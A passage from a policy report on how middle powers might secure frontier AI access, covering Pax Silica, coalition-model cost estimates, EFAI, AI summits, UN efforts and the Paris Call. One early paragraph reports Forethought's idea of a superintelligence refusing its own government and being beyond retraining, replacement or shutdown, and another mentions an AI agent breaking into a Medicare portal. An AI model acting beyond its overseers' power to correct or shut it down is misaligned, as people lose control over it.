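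The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of this plan. Forethought has the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in mind. Taiwan would have to supply the government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would risk the alliances that protect them from China and North Korea. Because ASML's machines contain American parts, Washington would have a legal way to obstruct the sales. Beijing might also restrict access to its own models. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider, but expects that to change as they understand how powerful AI could become.

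Under this plan, the United States could also break its promise once it no longer needs help. Forethought suggests that allies could demand "kill switches", some means of disabling American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would make the promise enforceable in principle, but it's hard to imagine any president giving foreign states control over what may be the country's most valuable infrastructure.

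As a last resort, Forethought wants allies to demand that any superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) refuse to help the United States dominate them. To check this, allies would need to know that nobody could later retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, a problem Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war". This promise is probably the hardest of them all to enforce, and the longer allies waited, the less power they would have to insist on it.

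Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that allies join a US-led partnership of governments and companies to develop frontier AI, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every one to two years.

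Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Washington would make the final decisions, but members could object or leave. Users abroad might reach the model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed organisation in each member country to run there. Sending the weights would give allies a much better guarantee of access, because a copy on German servers could keep working after a dispute with Washington. That copy would still fall behind without updates, and the United States might worry about the weights being stolen.

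Belfield thinks allies could press for a fair share by threatening to build a rival project with the same chips, talent and energy. But he concedes this is very much a second-best option, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection and could hardly count on Britain or France to replace it.

Allies have reason to be cautious, because contributing to an American project has not always secured access to it. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the atomic bomb project, and Britain obtained a written agreement on cooperation in 1943, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Turkey was a paying partner in the F-35 programme, and its companies made hundreds of parts for the jet. The United States still expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and the manufacturers found other suppliers. Countries that did receive the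 jets still need American software and spare parts. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that European operators fear Washington could effectively ground their aircraft by withholding updates.

Belfield wrote in September 2024, under an administration friendlier to alliances. Middle powers would benefit from such a partnership if a future president offered it, but they have little power to force that offer.

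### Pax Silica

The US government's actual offer is much looser. On 12 December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*). India joined in early 2026 and the EU in June. By August there were 25 signatories, including Germany and the Netherlands but not Canada, and the initiative now covers almost every chokepoint on Dada's list.

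The *Pax Silica Declaration*, about a page and a half long, commits members to cooperate on investment, minerals, chips, data centres and the protection of sensitive technology. On access, it promises only that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner, set a deadline or provide a way to settle disputes.

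EU governments noticed how little Pax Silica guaranteed. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that France and others wanted assurances that the United States would not use the initiative to divide them. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* says France had called the pact "colonisation". The Commission replied that the declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU free to regulate. It expected access to advanced chips because of a separate joint statement with the United States from August 2025, and said it would seek American confirmation that no export restrictions would apply. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* adds that the EU had promised in the same trade agreement to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

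The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports that at a Pax Silica summit in Washington that day, Helberg presented a separate statement on AI, which 35 countries signed, and said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". The next day the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for its list of American organisations. Japan, South Korea and the UK, members from the start, were still waiting, so the promise to "endeavor" had failed its first test within seven months.

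Members of Pax Silica have had few other benefits so far. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers it the best available group for coordinating AI supply chains but finds few tangible results. These include a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and a logistics project in Panama, which has a budget of $50 million according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

Ariga is more hopeful, arguing that the initiative makes American dependence on allies explicit and so gives them influence over the initiative's terms. South Korea and the Netherlands could, for instance, insist on common testing and incident reporting as a condition for joint projects. This is plausible, and a safety test is a much smaller request than guaranteed access. But Ariga gives no example of a member that has succeeded in imposing such a condition.

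In November 2026 the United States and several partners, including Japan, the UK, South Korea and India, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it provides for a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection, and that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

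If lithography machines and advanced memory go on the list, their owners will have agreed to share responsibility with Washington for protecting them, and using them as leverage against the United States would be more awkward. The owners could ask for something in exchange while the working groups are still drafting. A modest request would be a few weeks' notice before the United States restricts a model that members already use. Such notice would not have suited the emergency that officials thought they faced in June, but it would give a hospital time to switch to another model, and members could tell at once whether the US government had kept its word.

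## Could a coalition build its own frontier model?

A contract for access to a model leaves the final decision about that access with Washington or an American company. If a coalition trained its own model, its members would hold the weights and could run the model regardless of what either decided. No middle power has come close to the frontier alone, but countries can easily share the main cost of a frontier model.

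Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, but the cost of inference, or running the model, grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

Suppose a model costs $7 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each user. A country with 50 million users that trained it alone would pay $160 per user in the first year, including $140 for training. If ten such countries split the training cost equally, each would pay $34 per user, including $14 for training. The running cost would still be $20 per user, so each country could run the model at home at little extra cost.

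### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for a joint model. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, formerly the Indian government's principal scientific adviser. The memo compares four ways of getting frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions and forming a multinational partnership. Only the partnership rates well on all three of capability, sovereignty and cost. But the ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the one for capability assumes that the members' pooled resources would be enough.

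In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU gigafactories to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first sites will now open in mid-2028 at the earliest. Public money would pay for about a third of the gigafactories' computing equipment, so governments would control the equivalent of some 200,000 chips unless they rented more.

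Those chips would also be spread across several countries. Data centres far apart can share a training run, and France's supercomputing agency is working with the University of Bristol on methods for this. Abecassis and colleagues accept that clusters concentrated in one place will keep some advantage.

On talent, they report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This count is generous because it includes a Canadian who moved to California twenty years ago, and it would include a Russian, even though Russia would not be invited to join. Citation counts also favor famous older papers, while a new developer would mostly need people who have recently trained very large models. Still, the figure shows that many leading researchers have ties to countries that might join, and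 a well-funded project could persuade some of them to move.

Abecassis and colleagues expect reliability to be the partnership's commercial advantage. Hospitals, banks and power companies want to control an AI system and trust its results before they depend on it, and countries with strong courts and data protection could be well placed to sell them one. The partnership could also focus on research into trustworthy models, where it would not have to match American spending. The demand is probably real, but the memo does not estimate its size. American developers also want these customers, and few hospitals would accept a clearly weaker model just because a group of governments owned it.

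The memo projects that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, but warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable. Staying at the frontier costs far more than one run and one cluster, because a developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, staff and the next cluster.

### What $500 billion would buy

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) tried to estimate the cost of the whole project in June, days after the US government's order took Fable 5 offline. The essay is a plan and a warning, because Leicht thinks governments will almost certainly refuse to pay. Leicht argues that a joint frontier model makes sense only if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on to share them. These conditions resemble the Chokepoint World described by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues.

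| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies in member countries | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | $13 billion |
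| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The items therefore add up to about $500 billion, which matches Leicht's total. Leicht admits the compute figures could be well off but thinks they have the right order of magnitude. They are based on the project needing about as many chips as one major American developer has scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might need more experiments.

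Some of Leicht's smaller figures are inconsistent. Leicht budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but four years of that pay comes to only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. The staff costs that Leicht lists add up to $62.5 billion, not $65 billion. The $3 billion for electricity looks too low if it is meant to last four years, because at $70 per megawatt-hour it would run 5 gigawatts for about one year. These errors partly cancel out, and together they would change the total by only a few per cent.

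The price of the chips matters much more. Leicht's figures imply $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, while the EU's budget for its gigafactories is about €50,000 per chip. At the EU's price, the same number of chips would cost €150 billion, cutting the cost of the whole project by more than $100 billion. But Leicht expects an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market to pay extra, and the EU has yet to build a gigafactory for the price it has budgeted.

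Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founding members. Together they produce about $25 trillion a year, and the project would cost them 2 per cent of one year's output, or 0.5 per cent a year for four years. If they split the cost by size of economy, Germany would pay about $100 billion. If the UK, Japan and South Korea also joined, the cost would fall to about 1.4 per cent of the members' combined output for one year. NATO members have agreed to spend 3.5 per cent of output a year on core defence by 2035, so the coalition could afford the project if its governments considered it a matter of security.

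Leicht's list of close partners in the West and East Asia does not include Brazil or India. Countries not on the list could pay for guaranteed access to the model, at a level below the members' and without full voting rights. Brazil would then depend on several foreign governments instead of one, which is safer but would still not give it a share in the decisions.

The money would go to a single organisation run like a private AI company, with founders chosen for their research record. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it, separately from the technical work. Under Leicht's proposal, the organisation would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere but not keep their structures, because the best researchers think those companies have failed to reach the frontier. Governments would own the result and could later sell part of it. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion suggests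 a successful project might repay its cost, but a developer that stayed a year behind would be worth much less.

Leicht expects a frontier model about two years after the launch. This looks optimistic, because Carnegie estimates that a large data centre in the UK or Germany would take about three years or longer to build. Leicht replies that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the energy crisis of 2022. Until the new data centres opened, researchers would have to use rented chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster, and at that rate the $25 billion budget would last 20 months. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

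### American chips and the "coercion shield"

The project is meant to protect its members from the United States, but it would depend on American chips from the start. Nvidia designs the chips, and the US government could use existing legal powers to stop their export. The Oxford memo has the same weakness and acknowledges in a note that "sufficient computing power" in practice means American chips.

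The project would also need American AI agents. Agents already write and run much of the code at leading developers, and without them a new organisation would work far more slowly. Leicht reports that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for building frontier language models. Another developer might sell the coalition access to its agents under a large contract, for which Leicht budgets $3 billion. This dependence would decrease once the project had good coding agents of its own.

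Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against an export ban. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, the members would stop supplying chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia can't make chips without these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the US government on the coalition's behalf. Leicht thinks American officials who didn't expect the project to succeed would rather tolerate it than risk their own supply.

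This threat is more believable than a threat to withhold machines until Washington guarantees access to American models, because the coalition would only be asking the United States to let a profitable trade continue. But withholding South Korea's memory chips would be the fastest way to hurt Nvidia, and South Korea is not among the likely founders. Without it, the coalition would rely mainly on withholding ASML's machines, which would do little harm for a year or more, while a US export ban would hold up the project's next delivery at once.

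The danger would shrink over time, because the United States can't take back chips already running in Finland. The coalition would be most exposed in its first two years, when it had spent a great deal and received little. It would also use up its best leverage. If the members had promised to keep supplying ASML's machines in return for Nvidia's chips, they could not easily threaten to withhold the machines over access to Mythos 5.

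### Airbus, Galileo and CERN

Supporters of a joint model often mention Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers. Governments paid much of the early cost and ended up with valuable shares, which is the arrangement Leicht wants for AI. Airbus also began with American technology, including the General Electric engines on its first airliner. It survived even though the United States objected to the subsidies for decades and in 2019 put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods.

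Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It could take that long because airlines buy the same type of aircraft for decades, so a design that arrives a few years late can still sell. But an AI model that arrives two years late would compete with models that are free to download.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has a purpose closer to that of a sovereign model. It shows that a coalition can persist with such a project, but also that the work can take years longer than expected. European governments did not want to depend on GPS, which the American military controls. American officials lobbied against Galileo in 2001, and the two sides agreed in 2004 on how the systems would share radio frequencies. The EU had hoped to start services in 2008 but started them only in December 2016, after private companies failed to provide their share of the money and taxpayers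 took over the funding. Galileo was still useful because GPS had not changed much in those eight years.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows how countries can share a large machine. Its members pay according to national income, and CFG points to its mixed-nationality teams as a way to direct resources to the best projects instead of back to each contributor. But a frontier model would give coalition members reason to leave early with a discovery or keep one from the others. CERN's members have little reason to do either, because the laboratory publishes its results, which have little direct commercial or military value.

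### Would a model some months behind be enough?

The Oxford memo argues that its partnership is not "all-or-nothing", because a project that fell short of the frontier would still train engineers, build data centres and improve public services. Leicht thinks such a project is not worth pursuing as a response to American control, because its members would still lack the frontier model they needed.

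Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that a coalition could reach the frontier. They propose a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind it, which they think is probably affordable. They give no budget, but the cost trends described earlier allow a rough estimate, since a model a year behind the frontier costs about a seventh as much to train as a leading one. If everything in Leicht's estimate except the political compensation fell in proportion, such a model would cost about $60 billion over four years, or $15 billion a year. Salaries probably would not fall that much, so the total would probably be higher.

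A follower could pay for itself by keeping down the price of foreign AI. If the members spent $100 billion a year on foreign AI, the follower would have to lower prices by 15 per cent to break even. The members are unlikely to spend that much yet, since Anthropic's expected worldwide revenue in mid-2026 was less than $50 billion a year.

Two readers objected in the comments on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay. One asked why Europe should pay to enter a business that the essay predicts will be barely profitable, instead of backing companies that use cheap models. The essay defends the proposed model as insurance, not as a business. The other reader had helped write an earlier proposal for a "CERN for AI" but no longer supports a publicly funded rival to the leading developers. The reader also distrusted plans that rely on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind.

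Leicht's main argument against a fast follower is that the money is better spent on something else, whether or not the US government withholds the best models. If it does, followers can't study those models, train on their answers or even tell what they are trying to match, and the leaders' own coding agents would widen the gap. If it doesn't, middle powers can buy the models and don't need a follower.

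The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, one of which has already happened. A bank that lost Fable 5 in June needed an adequate substitute for less than three weeks, and a follower could have provided one. Access might also continue but become expensive or exclude some uses. Leicht accepts that followers slightly weaken American companies' bargaining position and are useful where the newest model doesn't matter, and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

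Supporters face a harder question about what a coalition model that trails the frontier would add to existing open models. As long as Moonshot and Amazon publish models like Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, any country can download a decent substitute for free. The coalition's model would matter most if both companies stopped publishing open models, or in defence and intelligence work, where a ministry might not trust weights from a foreign company. Trust seems the better reason to pay for a coalition model, since members could inspect the training data and oversee the training.

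Leicht also expects the United States to oppose a successful open follower. If the follower stayed four months behind, terrorists and hostile states could download a model with any dangerous new ability four months after it appeared, and American companies would have only that long to earn money from each model before a free one undercut it. Chinese developers already create much the same problem, but the US government has not banned their models. A coalition could reduce the objection by giving the weights only to its members' governments and approved companies, although this would do less to hold down prices.

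### Public models

Switzerland has already built a fully open public model, Apertus. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025, in versions of up to 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest version took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the frontier threshold.

Swiss institutions trained Apertus, but its distribution is international. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how a non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers the model free over the internet, using computers lent by public centres and companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia. A user's question may go to any of them. This shows that organisations in several countries can run one service without a treaty. But they are sharing inference, which each country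 could provide for itself, rather than training, where pooling would save the most.

Taylor and Tan want to share the training as well. Their "Airbus for AI" would be a public-private lab that trains a family of open base models. Developers such as Mistral and Cohere could then shift up to 70 per cent of their spending on basic training to adapting models and finding customers. They would still need to train their own models to compete if the shared ones were worse than those they make now.

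### A bet on new methods

European governments have mostly chosen the cheaper option of looking for a method that needs less compute. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), eight months after the date planned for the Frontier AI Initiative. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment.

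The lab will be a non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the lab would get 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly. Leicht's project would have 3 million chips and a budget of more than €400 billion.

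The lab will study new designs such as world models, which learn to predict how a physical environment changes. Germany's separate contest for new frontier labs has a budget of €125 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND advertises this contest, too, as a chance to "leapfrog the state of the art".

CFG argues that a non-profit can try methods that commercial developers neglect under pressure to release products. Leicht calls such efforts long shots, because a developer with far more chips and researchers would probably find a better method first. Both could be right. EFAI is cheap enough to be worth trying even with only a small chance of a breakthrough, but a government that needs a dependable alternative to American models by 2028 can't rely on it.

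EFAI would also find it hard to keep a breakthrough to itself. It intends to do open research, and if it published a method that made training ten times cheaper, American developers could use that method on clusters many times larger than EFAI's. CFG wants European researchers to protect their most sensitive work from theft. EFAI would then have to decide which results to withhold, and whether the seven founding governments, their private investors or other countries could use them.

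## What have international institutions given middle powers so far?

Signing an international declaration is far easier for a government than helping to build a frontier model, and governments have signed many about AI since 2023. An agreement is useful to a middle power if it changes what a frontier developer or a superpower does, or if it gives members information or access that they could not get alone. Most agreements so far have done neither, though a few have had more effect than their wording suggests.

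Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that international AI governance had failed because of the politics and economics of AI, not because governments lacked foresight. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. The think tank advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to coordinate afterwards. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) had described similar obstacles, but thought the most realistic plan was to strengthen the existing, weak institutions.

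### The AI summits

The British government held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Three more followed:

| Summit | What governments signed | The United States and China | Most concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Both signed | National testing institutes and an international scientific report |
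| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds | The US signed, China did not | 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, the US did not | Money for public-interest AI projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed spreading AI's benefits | Both signed | Developers promised to share data on AI use and to test models in more languages |

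The Seoul pledge probably did the most to change companies' conduct. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such frameworks, but several others did not. By the spring of 2025, about a dozen companies had published one.

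Meta published its framework in February 2025. It later kept the weights of its Muse Spark model closed, partly because of internal safety thresholds. Meta also had commercial reasons, and it might have set thresholds without a summit. But this is the closest any of the summits has come to affecting the release of a frontier model.

The Bletchley summit mainly produced information. Governments there commissioned a scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which any ministry can read, including those that can't afford their own testing institute.

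The later summits moved away from safety. The UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, partly because the statement did not cover national security well enough. In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected global governance of AI. The US signed the summit's declaration anyway, which suggests that signing committed it to little. India may still gain from the companies' promise on languages, if they keep it, because testers can learn little from an English test about how a model answers a farmer in Marathi.

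### A code, a treaty and a testing network

Japan started the Hiroshima Process during its 2023 G7 presidency, and that October the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven points include testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regulators in Brazil can compare these answers, which is a modest gain in information, but the companies write the answers themselves and the OECD does not check them.

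The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only one of these texts that can legally bind governments. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day, though a US president cannot ratify it without the Senate's support. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its rules to public authorities but can choose other ways to deal with private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It could therefore help a German citizen challenge a decision that a ministry made with AI, but it does not require OpenAI to test a model or report a breach.

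The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives its members practical help with testing AI models. Its institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. A model can seem safe or unsafe depending on how the tester phrases a question or scores an answer, so common methods let a small institute rely on tests done elsewhere. Ten members founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes: the United States, the UK, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany was represented only through the EU, and Brazil and India were not founding members.

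Access to closed models comes from agreements between individual institutes and developers, not from the network. The network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The institute's test of Claude Mythos in April 2026 attracted interest from many countries, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, planned to publish the institute's best practice at the network's meeting in July. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) reports that Canada renewed its AI security partnership with the UK on 13 October.

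Through these partnerships, Britain shares what it knows about testing with countries that don't have the same access. But the partnerships depend on Britain keeping that access, and Anthropic's reported refusal to share Mythos 5.1 shows how easily Britain could lose it. If other members of the network had agreed in advance to demand equal treatment for all their institutes, Anthropic would at least have had to refuse several governments at once.

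### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership and has moved slowly. In September 2024 its members agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first Global Dialogue took place in July. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

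The Dialogue was a real change for those 111 countries. It gave much less to Brazil, India and Germany, which had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and had been attending such meetings since.

The scientific panel has begun to produce information that governments can use. In a brief released on 22 November, it found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test models in their own languages. American developers have little commercial reason to run such tests, but a middle power could run them without anyone's permission.

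At the UN's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a joint call for control of frontier models. They wanted mandatory tests before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks on an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI became dangerously capable. The signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the European Commission, but not Brazil, India, France or the UK. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

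Guterres went further at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He called on UN members to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish within a year. That would be very fast, since they took 17 months to appoint the members of a scientific panel after agreeing on it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the timetable.

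Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies, to give every country a basic level of compute. The pools could provide access that no declaration has provided so far. Nobody has yet said how many chips they would hold or who would buy them.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Any government can write both conditions into its purchasing contracts. But these conditions would not have helped Australia in the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone there.

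### BRICS and China's organisation

Brazil, India and China belong to BRICS, whose leaders issued a statement on AI governance in July 2025 at a summit Brazil chaired in Rio de Janeiro. They said the UN should lead, and asked for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. The statement shows that Brazil and India can agree with China on principles, but it contains no promise by China to share particular models or chips, and no method for settling disputes about access.

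Later that month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan is among its members. The clearest sign so far that the organisation matters is the US State Department's draft warning to Pax Silica members against joining rival groups. Membership could become valuable if China limited exports of its models but exempted members. Without such an exemption, Kazakhstan would have gained very little from joining and would have annoyed Washington.

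### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were six states and ten companies:

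| | Signed on the first list |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (United States); Mistral AI (France); Cohere (Canada); Black Forest Labs (Germany); Domyn (Italy); Synthesia (UK); Sakana AI (Japan) |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join Macron's Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Four civil society groups signed alongside AI firms.

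The version of the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but no longer includes Sakana AI. Neither version includes Germany, Brazil, India or the EU. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have a way of shutting the models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that a company is still testing. It would have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

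Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on as before. The signatories see value in sharing information about incidents quickly and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline, whereas the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed, does. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth.

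EU members therefore gain little from the Paris Call, but Canada and Norway could gain more, because neither has the kind of powers over developers that the EU's AI Office has. The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. If OpenAI and Anthropic have added nothing to it by the end of 2027, the promise will have failed.

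Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. That would strengthen a voluntary text and extend it to Google and Meta. France can't do this alone, since the EU sets most of the conditions for selling AI in the single market. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it chairs the group in 2027. The United States, China, Brazil, India and the EU will all take part, but G20 leaders decide by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block anything stronger than the Paris text.

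### Military AI as a test case

Since 2014, governments at the UN have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human decisions. These talks give middle powers a much longer record to learn from than the AI summits do. Most of the talks have taken place under a convention on conventional weapons, where any state can block an agreement. Ariga recounts that the experts there have still not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

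Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons then turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, 152 states, including Brazil, Germany and the United States, voted for a resolution that expressed concern about these weapons and asked for a report. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, and 11 states abstained. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to five, but this time the United States voted against it, as did Russia.

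The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by very large majorities but led only to a report and some consultations. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. He was still calling for a ban when he later spoke in Bridgetown.

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a less formal approach with REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Governments, companies and researchers take part, and the resulting texts recommend practices such as legal reviews and continued human involvement. More than 60 states endorsed the outcomes in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

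Ariga says support declined because governments feared accepting limits that their rivals would not, and because some were unsure where their relations with Washington or Beijing were heading. Support fell as military AI became more useful, which is a bad sign for civilian agreements too. In its 2026 AI strategy, the US defence department calls for forces to be using frontier models within 30 days of public release, and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The REAIM process does not appear to have slowed this down.

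REAIM may still have helped its organisers' armed forces. A Dutch officer can use its guidance when deciding how to test a targeting system, regardless of what the Pentagon does. But Dutch and South Korean forces plan to fight alongside American ones, so in a joint operation they may have to rely on American systems that have not been through the same checks.

### The charter proposal and the Canada–EU summit

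A smaller group of countries can agree on more than the UN can. Before the Canada–EU summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a Middle Power Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1941. Under the charter, democracies would promise to defend their independence together and to cooperate on essential technologies.

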